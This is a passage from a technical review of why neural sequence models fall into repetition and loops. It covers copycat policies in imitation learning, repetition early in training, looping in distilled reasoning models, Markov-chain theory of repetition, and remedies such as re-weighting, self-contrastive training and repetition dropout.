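Korzeniowski and Widmer then merged each run of identical labels into one, so that every step was a chord change. The typical probability of the correct chord rose to 0.20 for the network, compared with 0.10 for the Markov chain. The network could now recognise progressions from earlier in the same song, and in the Beatles' "A Hard Day's Night" it mostly gave them higher probability as they recurred. *Automatic Chord Recognition with Higher-Order Harmonic Language Modelling* (2018) built on this by using separate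 models for which chord comes next and how long each chord lasts.

### The copycat problem

The shortcut is easiest to see in imitation learning, because a robot or car that copies its last action visibly fails. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a model learns to predict an expert's next action from recorded observations. As in teacher forcing, the history during training comes from the expert rather than the model.

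*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The expert driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates. A policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong in only one frame of the recording, so recovering that action is enough to nearly maximise the training objective. When the policy drives by itself, the previous action is its own, so the car keeps braking indefinitely.

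The policy can infer the previous action from two successive camera frames, so it does not need that action as an input. Earlier researchers had found that giving a policy a longer history often made it drive worse, even though it predicted expert actions in held-out recordings better. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this, because it would have made those predictions worse.

To test the explanation, Wen and colleagues cloned experts in six simulated movement tasks. The policies received joint positions from the two latest time steps, but no velocities. The researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's behaviour and once on the clone's. The clone's actions were more predictable in all six tasks. The table shows results for four tasks, including the clone's reward when it ran by itself.

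| Task | Prediction error, expert | Prediction error, clone | Reward, expert | Reward, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0011 | 1,780 | 293 |
| Humanoid | 0.69 | 0.018 | 4,963 | 565 |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 2,428 | 592 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 1,336 | 820 |

A low prediction error can also result from failure, since a body that has fallen over or is standing still varies its actions little. The individual failures are more informative. One Walker2d agent fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it. Some HalfCheetah agents never started to move.

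As a remedy, Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent this. The second network also receives the expert's current action, so the policy is not pushed to discard information that both actions share. The full method raised the reward to 1,086 on Hopper, 1,296 on Walker2d and 1,250 on HalfCheetah, but only to 671 on Humanoid.

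The training objective can be a poor guide to performance. On Hopper, a simplified version had about ten times the plain clone's error in predicting the expert's next action (0.0095 compared with 0.0009), but its reward was more than twice as high.

### Giving more weight to moments of change

A year later, much of the same team tried a simpler remedy on camera images. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, first worked out when copying wins. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of frames in which the previous actions do not predict the next one, and count each such miss as an error of 1. Training will prefer copying to the policy that performs best in the world if

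$$\text{error of the best-performing policy on the expert's data} > \epsilon$$

If the expert changes action in 1% of frames, a policy that copies the previous action has an average error of 0.01. A policy that drives well must have a lower error to score better, which is harder when the recordings are noisy and the images are complicated. This argument is informal, because some third policy might beat both.

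The remedy raises the cost of missing a change. A small network $\psi$ learns to predict each action from past actions alone, and its squared error marks the frames where copying fails:

$$\text{APE}_t=\left(\psi(a_{t-1},a_{t-2},\dots)-a_t\right)^2$$

Training then multiplies each frame's loss by a weight that grows with this action prediction error. The softmax version uses weights proportional to $\exp(\tau\cdot\text{APE}_t)$ that add up to 1 in each batch. A larger $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer frames. The step version gives a fixed high weight to frames above a chosen percentile of error and a weight of 1 to all others.

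Wen and colleagues tested the step version in the densest traffic setting of CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows the share of trips each policy completed, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Training method | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Frame history | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Frame history, more weight on changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |
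| Frame history, more weight on rare actions | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Frame history, more weight on the policy's own errors | 3.0% | 10.0% |

When the car's speed was provided, re-weighting made the history-based policy perform only as well as one that used a single frame. Re-weighting helped more when the policy had to infer the speed from earlier frames. Other ways of re-weighting made driving worse than no re-weighting, so the choice of frames matters a lot. In three image-based movement tasks, the softmax version raised rewards by 25% to 33% over plain cloning with history.

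In the 5% example, extra weight could not help the model predict when to change. A driving policy does receive a cue, the light turning green, and extra weight on that frame increases the benefit of learning it. With very steep weights, however, the policy fitted ordinary frames so poorly that the car sometimes left its lane.

The problem persists in robotics. *BPP* (2026) describes it as a well-studied failure and says that adding past observations often hurts performance. But copying is not inevitable. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that recent diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, made too little use of past actions. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones tripled their performance on tasks that need a long memory.

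### Repetition in the first steps of training

Copying the last output helps a driving model match its training data because the data rarely change. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found strong repetition even in models that it hardly helps. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic problems with known answers.

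In the main task, the moving-window sum, the model reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. It must output the first number and then the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. For the shorter input 5, 9, 14, 2, the correct output is 5, 14, 6, 16. Neighbouring sums share one input, so they are equal only when their other inputs match. As a result, about 6% of neighbouring output pairs in the training data are repeats.

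The researchers measured repetition as the share of adjacent token pairs in the model's greedy output whose two tokens were identical. This share was low before training and rose to about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps. The model soon learned to output the first number correctly, but its loss then stayed almost flat for a while before dropping suddenly as the model learned the rest. Repetition began to fall before this drop, while the loss was still almost flat.

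The hidden states, the vectors from which the network computes its logits at each position, changed in the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Early in training, the average cosine similarity between hidden states at different output positions, excluding the first, reached about 0.95. When the vectors are almost parallel, the final layer receives nearly the same information at every position, so the same token tends to get the highest logit.

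Gopalani and Hu traced the problem to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current position. They intervened in several ways:

- Multiplying the attention scores of the relevant inputs by 10 from the start of training kept the peak similarity near 0.6. The model repeated less and learned the task sooner.
- Multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 kept the model repetitive for longer and delayed learning.
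- When the researchers copied the attention and embedding weights from a finished model and retrained the rest, the flat stretch and the strong repetition disappeared. Copying the embeddings, or the feed-forward layers that follow attention, had no such benefit.

These results suggest that the model repeats because it has not yet learned which inputs matter at each position. This cause differs from the copy shortcut, in which the previous output is useful evidence for the next one. The paper does not explain why attention is slow to learn or why the resulting errors are repetitions.

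A second task tested whether the model was amplifying repeats in its training data. In this prefix-sum task, each output was the running total of the inputs, again modulo 17. No input was zero, so consecutive outputs always differed. Consecutive repeats in the model's output never rose noticeably during training, but early on the model used only a few distinct tokens, and the average similarity of its hidden states rose to 0.8. The data thus influenced the form of the repetition, but the model's output lacked variety even without consecutive repeats to imitate. In a third task, where every correct output was a copy of the first input, the loss had no flat stretch, so repetitive sequences are also easier to learn.

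Gopalani and Hu then checked versions of real language models saved early in training. Four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, wrote eight tokens in reply to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and above 0.9 a few steps later, and many replies consisted of a single repeated token, such as a line break. OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters, had a similarity of 0.93 at step 150 but 0.43 at step 600, so this early phase cannot by itself explain why finished models loop.

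Part of the bias may exist before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random text to untrained transformers and found that one model's favourite token was the top prediction 58.5 times as often as in a random baseline. They attribute this to hidden states that already point in similar directions, an effect that was stronger in larger models and with longer inputs. In Gopalani and Hu's one-layer model, the similarity appeared only after training began. The difference in depth may explain the discrepancy, and in Pythia the similarity was already far from zero before training.

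### From repeated symbols to reused words

Copying the last token is rarely correct in prose. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (Guan and Huang, 2023) reports that only 17% of tokens in human-written Wikipedia text had appeared among the preceding 16. A rule that always repeats the last token would therefore be right less than 17% of the time, and probably far less. The figures from driving and chord labels do not apply to text.

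Welleck and colleagues also found that nearly half of all tokens have appeared among the preceding 128, so reusing words from further back works much better than repeating the last one. Text is therefore more like the merged chord sequence, in which immediate repeats are gone but familiar progressions return. In text too, a model can score well on true histories by relying on recent content, then get stuck when that content is its own output. Sound coded as tokens may be closer to driving, because neighbouring tokens can describe the same held note or silence.

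Guan and Huang looked for a preference for repetition early in training. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, 100 times over, and recorded how often its top prediction was a word already in the passage. At first this happened at about 90% of positions, even when the model was given the true text to continue. Accuracy also improved faster on repeated words than on new ones.

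After 1,500 steps, the loss on unseen text began to rise, which is when developers usually stop training. At that point, the model still predicted many more repeated words than the text contained. Further training reduced the excess, but the model began to overfit and its continuations no longer suited the prompts. A later test also linked loops to the training data. The looping rate fell from 60% to 2% when neighbouring sentences in that data shared almost no words.

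Their remedy, self-contrastive training, uses an early version of the model as an example of what to avoid. Let $f_0$ be the logits of this frozen version and $f_1$ those of the model still in training. The loss is computed from

$$f=f_1+w f_0$$

Here $w$ is a fixed number (4 in the experiments) if the true next token is new to the passage and the early version wrongly predicts a repeated one. Otherwise $w$ is 0. Because $f_0$ already pushes towards repetition in these cases, $f_1$ has to push the other way to predict the right token. The final model uses $f_1$ alone.

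With greedy decoding on Wikipedia text, the share of tokens that had already appeared in the previous 128 fell from 83% to 62%, compared with 46% in human text. Distinct-4 rose from 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.84 for human text. With nucleus sampling, the ordinary model was already close to human text on both measures, leaving little room for improvement. Guan and Huang tested only GPT-2 and warned that much larger models might behave differently.

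### Reasoning models that loop more than their teachers

Pipis and colleagues looked for learning errors in recent reasoning models. Many small reasoning models are distilled, which means developers train a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher". The researchers gave nine open models the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. The table shows how often six of the models looped at temperature 0.

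| Model | Outputs that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

Within each family, larger models looped less. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, though, because two models with 32 billion parameters looped at rates of 37% and 4%. Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Phi-4-reasoning instead looped more on easy problems, because it often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that it was about to present it.

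Looping fell as the temperature rose. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) found the same when Qwen3-8B reviewed 200 stories, with loops falling from 14.5% under greedy decoding to 4.5% at temperature 1. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models' failed attempts at AIME problems.

A student model that learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping, and they built an artificial task to show how such errors could produce it. In the task, a path leads from a start point to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of connections and must write out a walk to the goal. In the training examples, each step goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability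 0.3.

Going back is easy to learn. Choosing the right branch is hard, because the model would have to trace the route backwards from the goal. A model that cannot tell the branches apart does best by dividing the 0.7 evenly among them. In general, if the easy action has probability $p$ and the correct action is indistinguishable from $n$ candidates, the loss is lowest at

$$q_{\text{easy}}=p,\qquad q_{\text{each candidate}}=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

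With five branches, each gets a probability of 0.14, so greedy decoding selects going back, at 0.3, and the walk shuttles between start and junction. The paper calls this risk aversion. Repetition was the most likely choice in the data for the 5% example, whereas here the data make moving forward more than twice as likely as going back, and the model goes back because it cannot recognise the right branch.

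A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much as the formula predicts. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, although choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter branches, the model learned to choose correctly and stopped looping. These are the corrected figures, from models that Pipis and colleagues retrained after a reader reported a bug.

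Another version of the task removed this difficulty. The training walks picked a branch at random, went to its end, and returned to the start if the goal was not there. The model learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2 for each branch, but its small errors persisted, and the top-ranked branch stayed the same between consecutive visits to the junction 80% of the time. Greedy decoding therefore kept entering the same branch, 12 times in an average walk, and reached the goal in only 44% of tests. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same 60% of the time, although greedy decoding never chose it, so the model's own choices don't fully explain the persistence.

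This second kind of loop may not be due to an error in learning. A perfect model would give each of the five branches a probability of exactly 0.2, and greedy decoding would still loop if it always broke the tie the same way. The remedy that worked was to make already visited branches slightly less likely in the training walks. Greedy decoding then succeeded every time and never entered a branch twice.

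Raising the temperature helps in both versions because the model sometimes picks an option other than the most probable one. In the version with small errors, the model then succeeded in 99% of tests, with walks as short as those of a perfect model. In the harder version, even when the training walks included some exploration of wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 succeeded in 72% of tests and needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect model. The randomness broke the loops, but the model still gave the right branch too little probability. The OpenThinker3 students likewise continued to write longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures.

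Very little looping data in training was enough to make the model strengthen a loop once it had begun. One training walk in a thousand went back and forth endlessly between the start and the junction. The model behaved almost normally at first, but after several returns to the start, the probability of going back again rose towards 1.

The step from branches to sentences is harder to verify because an idea in a proof has no fixed wording whose probability could be measured. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) also points out that experiments of this kind establish causes by training models for the purpose, so they cover only a few models and a single training recipe.

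Pipis and colleagues compared the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, directly with its teacher on the letter-pairing problem. They cut the student's answer just before its final loop and had both models continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight, which fits the idea that the student gives too little probability to steps that make progress. On a second problem, they cut the answer after the student had already repeated the same lines of arithmetic several times. Under greedy decoding, the teacher fell into the same loop in all five attempts.

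## Mathematical models of how loops form

Under greedy decoding, any text that never ends must eventually loop, however well the model is trained, as Pakniyat (2026) proves in a control-theoretic study of language models. A model reads a limited number of recent tokens, its context window, and greedy decoding always picks the same next token for the same window. Because the number of possible windows is finite, a text that never ends must eventually repeat one, and everything that followed that window the first time then repeats too.

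This argument cannot explain the loops that people see. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which allows about $10^{4814}$ full windows. If the token after each window were arbitrary, a window would typically first recur after about $10^{2407}$ steps. Holtzman and colleagues' GPT-2 outputs looped within 200 tokens, before the window was full, when each context was longer than the last and so none could recur. An explanation of these loops must show why a model continues so many different contexts in the same way.

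The effect is easy to see in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), where models paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 50 rounds. With greedy decoding, they usually settled within a few rounds on one sentence or a short cycle of similar ones. The number of possible sentences is enormous, but many lead to the same paraphrase.

A model that samples its output can stay in one region of its state space for a long time, even though nothing forces it into a cycle. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny model with a two-symbol vocabulary and a context window of three tokens. The influence of the starting text faded after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2, but it had not faded after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

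### If only the last token mattered

If the next token depended only on the current one, greedy output would cycle as soon as any token recurred. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a fixed, randomly chosen successor for each token, this would take about 280 steps on average. If the next token depended on the last two tokens, it would take about 63,000 steps. We would therefore expect loops within a few hundred tokens if the choice of token depended mostly on very recent text.

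Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, show that as a text grows to $t$ tokens, the final hidden state approaches a function of the current token alone, with a mean squared error that shrinks like $1/t$. This happens because attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, and that average converges when the text is long and statistically stable. Loops then correspond to single tokens or short cycles that attract the process. But the proof assumes that tokens far apart are nearly independent, whereas in a loop a token a thousand positions back determines the current one exactly, so the theorem at best describes the text before a loop starts.

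Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) reach a stricter result in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* for models that read the input with one network and write the output with another. They assume limited numerical precision and no information about token positions. If such a model never stops under a deterministic decoding rule, its output ends in a cycle that contains each token at most once. The network can detect whether something has occurred earlier in the output, but not where. Eventually nothing it can detect occurs for the first time, and from then on the current token alone determines the next. Most language models do receive position information, and their loops often repeat a token within a single cycle, as in "the 1st Battalion, the 2nd Battalion".

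### Inflow

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2021) model text as a first-order Markov chain, in which the probability of each word depends only on the word before it. The chain is described by a table $B$, where $B_{ij}$ is the probability that word $j$ comes right after word $i$. Each row adds up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the text ends. The chance of being back at word $i$ after $k$ steps is $(B^k)_{ii}$.

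In their definition, a passage repeats when a loop from a word back to itself is followed at once by an identical loop. Let $s$ be the average number of words that can follow a word. There are about $s^k$ routes of $k$ steps, and the text has to take the same one twice. Averaging over routes and words gives the average repetition probability:

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{s^k}$$

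The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Despite its name, $R$ can exceed 1, because the derivation replaces $\left((B^k)_{ii}\right)^2$ with the larger $(B^{2k})_{ii}$. Under greedy decoding, $s=1$ and a single cycle anywhere in the table makes $R$ infinite.

Fu and colleagues then derive an upper bound:

$$R\le\frac{\lVert B^2\rVert_*}{\min_i\left\{\tfrac12\left(s-\text{out}_i\right)+\tfrac12\left(s-\text{in}_i\right)\right\}}$$

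The numerator is the sum of the singular values of $B^2$, a measure of the table's overall size. The terms $\text{out}_i$ and $\text{in}_i$ are the sums of row $i$ and column $i$ of $B^2$. The bound holds if the diagonal entries of $sI-B^2$ are large enough compared with its other entries. A word that many words predict strongly has high inflow, which shrinks the denominator and raises the bound. By this account, a word can be frequent without causing loops if no particular word predicts it strongly.

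A language of three words, "and", "rain" and "wind", shows the effect. After each word, the text ends with probability 0.1, and no word ever follows itself. In the even version, each word is followed by either of the other two with probability 0.45 each. In the high-inflow version, "rain" and "wind" are each followed by "and" with probability 0.8 and by each other with probability 0.1, while the probabilities after "and" stay the same.

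| Quantity | Even | High inflow |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of moving to "and" from the other two words | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Chance of being back at "and" after two steps | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Chance that "rain and" follows another "rain and" | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| $R$ | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| Upper bound on $R$ | 1.02 | 1.26 |

Here the theory works as intended, but $R$ does not always rise when inflow does. Suppose words can also follow themselves, and every word leads to each of the three with probability 0.3. If the probability of "and" then rises to 0.7 and the others fall to 0.1 each, the share of words that repeat the previous one goes from 33% to 63%, but $R$ stays exactly the same, at 0.37. The upper bound on $R$ does rise, from 0.37 to 0.67, so in this case it is a better guide to repetition than $R$ itself.

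Another version of the bound grows as the probabilities in $B$ become more unequal, which fits the finding that low temperatures cause more loops. This version also implies that top-k and top-p sampling do not reduce repetition at a fixed temperature, because discarding unlikely tokens concentrates probability on the rest. Fu and colleagues conclude that these methods help only by making higher temperatures usable.

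They also conclude that language causes the problem because it contains too many high-inflow words. But human writers use the same words and almost never loop. High inflow may make any writer, human or model, likely to return to "and"; the difference is whether the writer then continues with new text.

### Merging predictable pairs

The proposed remedy, rebalanced encoding, changes the vocabulary before training. It counts how often each word follows another and merges every pair whose transition probability exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ into a single token. For example, "involved in" becomes one token, so the model no longer has a separate step from "involved" to "in". The algorithm repeats the counting and merging until no pair exceeds the threshold or it reaches a set number of rounds.

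Fu and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia text and tuned most of the methods so that the perplexity of the output was close to that of human text.

| Method | Words belonging to a repeated pair | Perplexity relative to human text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 92% | 0.15 |
| Pure sampling | 16% | 7.32 |
| Temperature 0.75 | 41% | 1.06 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 32% | 1.09 |
| Rebalanced encoding, γ = 0.08 | 29% | 1.01 |

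In German–English translation, the share of words in repeated pairs fell from 5.1% with greedy decoding to 4.2% with $\gamma=0.1$. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 0.352 to 0.350. With $\gamma=0.02$, the share fell to 2.2%, but BLEU fell to 0.335.

The improvement over top-p sampling is modest, and part of it could be an artifact of counting if the scores treat a merged pair as one word. Human raters gave the rebalanced texts 3.40 out of 5 for lack of repetition, compared with 3.38 for top-p sampling and 3.34 for greedy decoding. Because the raters barely distinguished greedy decoding from the other methods, the ratings are weak evidence about any of them. The printed sample does come to an end, but it is still repetitive. It puts a battalion in "Operation Iraqi Freedom" four times, in sentences that are nearly identical except for the month, which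 is always in 1971.

### Models that should end but don't

A chain like the three-word language ends sooner or later if words are drawn from its full probabilities. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, asked when the decoding rule removes this guarantee. They call a model consistent if it gives endless texts a total probability of zero. A model is consistent if its hidden states stay within fixed bounds, because the end token's probability is then at least some constant $\xi>0$ at every step. The chance that the text has not ended after $t$ steps is therefore at most $(1-\xi)^t$. With $\xi=0.001$, this bound is about 0.005% after 10,000 tokens.

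Greedy decoding, beam search and truncation sampling can all discard the end token. If the end token replaces "cat", which had a probability of 0.05, in the earlier example with "mat", "sofa", "roof" and "cat", and the probabilities never change, pure sampling stops after 20 tokens on average. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the end token at every step, so it always generates endless text, which has probability zero under the model.

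This failure occurs when the end token stays outside the set of candidates forever. Welleck and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing a consistent network that always ranks the end token last. Endless text need not be repetitive, since top-p sampling could keep mixing "mat", "sofa" and "roof". With greedy decoding, however, the counting argument applies, so text that never ends must eventually cycle.

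In their experiments, the problem also arose in trained models. They gave small recurrent networks the first ten tokens of Wikipedia sentences and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. Under greedy decoding, 12.4% of continuations from the simpler type of network and 1.5% from the more advanced type reached that length. None did under pure sampling. GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, reached a 500-token limit in 37.9% of cases under greedy decoding.

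One fix is to keep the end token among the candidates in top-k and top-p sampling, however unlikely it is. The text then ends with certainty, although Welleck and colleagues note that it can still get into a repetitive cycle first. Greedy decoding needs a different fix, because a candidate with low probability never wins. Their self-terminating model computes the probability of ending as

$$p_t(\text{end})=1-\prod_{i=0}^{t}a_i,\qquad 0<a_i\le 1-\varepsilon$$

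The network sets each $a_i$, but the product can only shrink, so the probability of ending rises at every step. Once that probability passes one half, greedy decoding must stop. With $\varepsilon=0.0025$, the value for GPT-2, this happens after 277 tokens at the latest. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, it could take up to 6,931 tokens, which explains why a few outputs from the small networks still passed 1,500 tokens at that setting.

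The self-terminating GPT-2 always stopped within the limit, but its perplexity on human text rose from 20.9 to 27.3. The guarantee also depends only on length, so a greedy output has to end by token 277 even if the text is good and unfinished, and a loop that starts at token 20 may run for another 250 tokens.

### What a chain of words leaves out

In the high-inflow language, the chance of another "rain and" is 0.36 whether there has been one copy or fifty. The probability of ten more copies in a row is about 1 in 27,000, so the chain predicts that nearly all loops end quickly. In real models, the chance of another copy rises as copies accumulate, an effect called self-reinforcement. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured it by giving models a sentence repeated up to 100 times. A chain that depends on the last $m$ tokens can represent this rise only until the copies fill those $m$ tokens.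 Fu and colleagues' chain has $m=1$, so it can't represent the rise at all.

They extend their result to models whose probabilities change from step to step, treating each change as independent random noise with an average of zero. Self-reinforcement, the effect that keeps loops going, changes probabilities in one direction depending on what came before, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also requires more than four possible successors per word on average, which rules out greedy decoding.

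Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, describe a chain that does reinforce itself. They show that a single attention layer, under simplifying assumptions, multiplies each transition probability $\pi_{ij}$ by the share $m_j$ of the context that consists of token $j$:

$$P(j\mid\text{context})=\frac{m_j\,\pi_{ij}}{\sum_l m_l\,\pi_{il}}$$

Suppose the basic probabilities are always 0.5 for "and" and 0.25 each for "rain" and "wind". If each word has occurred once, the next word is "and" with probability 0.5. If "and" has occurred ten times and the others once each, that probability is 0.91. Each use of a word makes its next use more likely, so the output can collapse onto one or a few tokens. This model is severely limited, because a token that is absent from the context has $m_j=0$ and can never appear.

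Another weakness of Fu and colleagues' analysis is that $R$ is one number for the whole table. Suppose that under greedy decoding "rain" and "wind" lead to each other and "and" leads to the end. $R$ is infinite, yet a text that starts with "and" stops at once. GPT-2 ran to the limit on 38% of Wikipedia openings and finished normally on the rest, and an average over the vocabulary does not show which openings belong to which group.

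## Controlled tests of context and training data

In a chain with fixed probabilities, the fiftieth copy of a sentence is no more likely than the second. Researchers can test how a trained network behaves by putting copies of a sentence in its context and measuring the probability of another. They can also change the training data without changing the context.

### Planting copies in the context

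People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu, Liu and colleagues report in *Learning to Break the Loop* that the rate is 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on this collection, and it still got stuck repeating whole sentences under greedy decoding. In one continuation it kept repeating that a crater lay on the southern edge of the northern highlands.

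The researchers collected 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one 100 times and gave the result to the model. For the sentence "I love oranges", they compared

$$p(\text{oranges}\mid\text{I love})\quad\text{with}\quad p(\text{oranges}\mid\text{I love oranges. I love})$$

Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability of the sentence's $l$-th token when $n$ copies come before it. For a sentence of $L$ tokens, the average probability and the share of tokens whose probability has risen are

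$$\text{TP}_n=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}p_{n,l},\qquad \text{IP}_n=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\left[p_{n,l}>p_{0,l}\right]$$

A third measure, the winner rate, counts a token only if its probability has risen and it is the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would select.

In all three sets, more than 90% of tokens were more probable the second time a sentence appeared than the first. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for repeating the previous sentence. Some of the rise could come from having any context, because no text precedes the first occurrence. Some could also come from a shared subject, since a sentence about craters is easier to predict after another one about craters. But tokens in the random strings also became more probable, even though those strings have no subject.

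As copies accumulated, all three measures rose and eventually levelled off. Missing context cannot explain this self-reinforcement, because the tenth copy already has plenty of text before it. Chen and Wang later found a similar steep early rise in eleven newer models.

The effect was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. The probabilities of Wikipedia and book sentences rose faster and higher than those of random strings. When Xu and colleagues split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding produces high-probability sentences like these. In the crater loop, which the model generated itself, the probability of "located" also rose almost steadily with each copy.

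These results better explain why a loop continues than why it starts. To start one, the model has to choose the sentence's first word again, and an average over all the words reveals little about that choice. Sampling can also end a loop, because one unexpected word breaks the match with the earlier copies. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, in which models that sampled from the full distribution wrote good text after a repetitive opening.

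### Larger models and partial copies

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, tested two families of open models, OPT and LLaMA, with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. After the words "Answer is", LLaMA-7B at first gave "A" a probability of 0.03, which rose to almost 1 when the context contained several copies of "Answer is A".

Repeated random strings also approached a probability of 1, so in these models an unlikely sentence is nearly as prone to repetition as a likely one. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference from the earlier result comes from larger models or more training data. The smallest OPT model also showed strong reinforcement, even though it has fewer parameters than the model Xu and colleagues used, so the amount of data may matter more.

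Inexact copies can also raise a token's probability. The researchers kept two tokens of each random sentence fixed and replaced all the others with new random tokens in every copy. The probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions when the two were adjacent. It rose to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, and the distance made little difference. This may help explain loops that keep a sentence frame and change the details, such as the basketball biography with a new date in every sentence.

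Some of this behaviour is correct. Yan and colleagues found that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. A model that fits its training data well should therefore raise the probability of words it has just read.

The same reasoning can apply to whole sentences, even though people rarely repeat them. Suppose one document in 10,000 consists of a single repeated sentence, with a 0.99 probability of another copy after each one. In all other documents, the probability that an exact copy follows a sentence is 0.0002. A perfectly calibrated model would give the first repeat a probability of 0.0003. After one repeat, the probability of another would be 0.33, and after two it would be 0.99, because the text is almost certainly one of the rare documents. The inference fails in generation because the model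 produced the copies, so they are no longer evidence about the document.

The network may also process planted copies differently from natural loops. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt, and finds that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Attention also contributes differently in the first few repetitions than in later ones. A context with 100 planted copies is probably more like a late stage of a loop than its beginning.

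### Sorting the training data by repetition

If models learn to repeat from their training text, more repetitive text should produce more repetitive models. Li, Lan and colleagues (*Repetition In Repetition Out*, 2023) tested this on Wikipedia articles, web pages, court opinions, medical papers and scientific preprints. They scored each text by its share of repeated bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words). They sorted each dataset by this score, divided it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part.

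Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. They also amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold. However, two datasets with the same score could lead to different amounts of repetition in the output, so the score does not capture everything that affects repetition. Sorting the texts by repetition may also have separated them by subject, style or length.

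A later model, Llama 2, also repeated itself more after fine-tuning on more repetitive data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter version on two sets of instructions and answers. In Alpaca, a common set, 5.5% of bigrams were repeats, and after training on it the model produced 15% repeats. In a set built from Wikipedia text, 10.3% of bigrams were repeats, and after training on it the model produced 54%, compared with 48% for the original model. The two sets also differ in content and format, which may account for part of the gap. Larger OPT models repeated less up to 6.7 billion parameters, but models beyond that size improved little, and the 66-billion-parameter version still wrote highly repetitive text.

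Training data may also explain why severe looping returned in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues point out that these models learn from long chains of thought full of backtracking and reflection on earlier steps.

### Repetition dropout

Li and colleagues then looked for a way to change how much repetition a model can use while keeping the full dataset. Their method, repetition dropout, hides repeated phrases from the attention layers during training:

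1. Find every n-gram that occurs more than once in a training text.
2. For each of these n-grams, decide at random whether to hide it, with probability 0.6 in the main experiments.
3. If the choice is to hide it, block attention to all its copies.
4. Make a fresh random selection for each layer of the network.
5. Train with the usual loss on every token, and generate text later without hiding anything.

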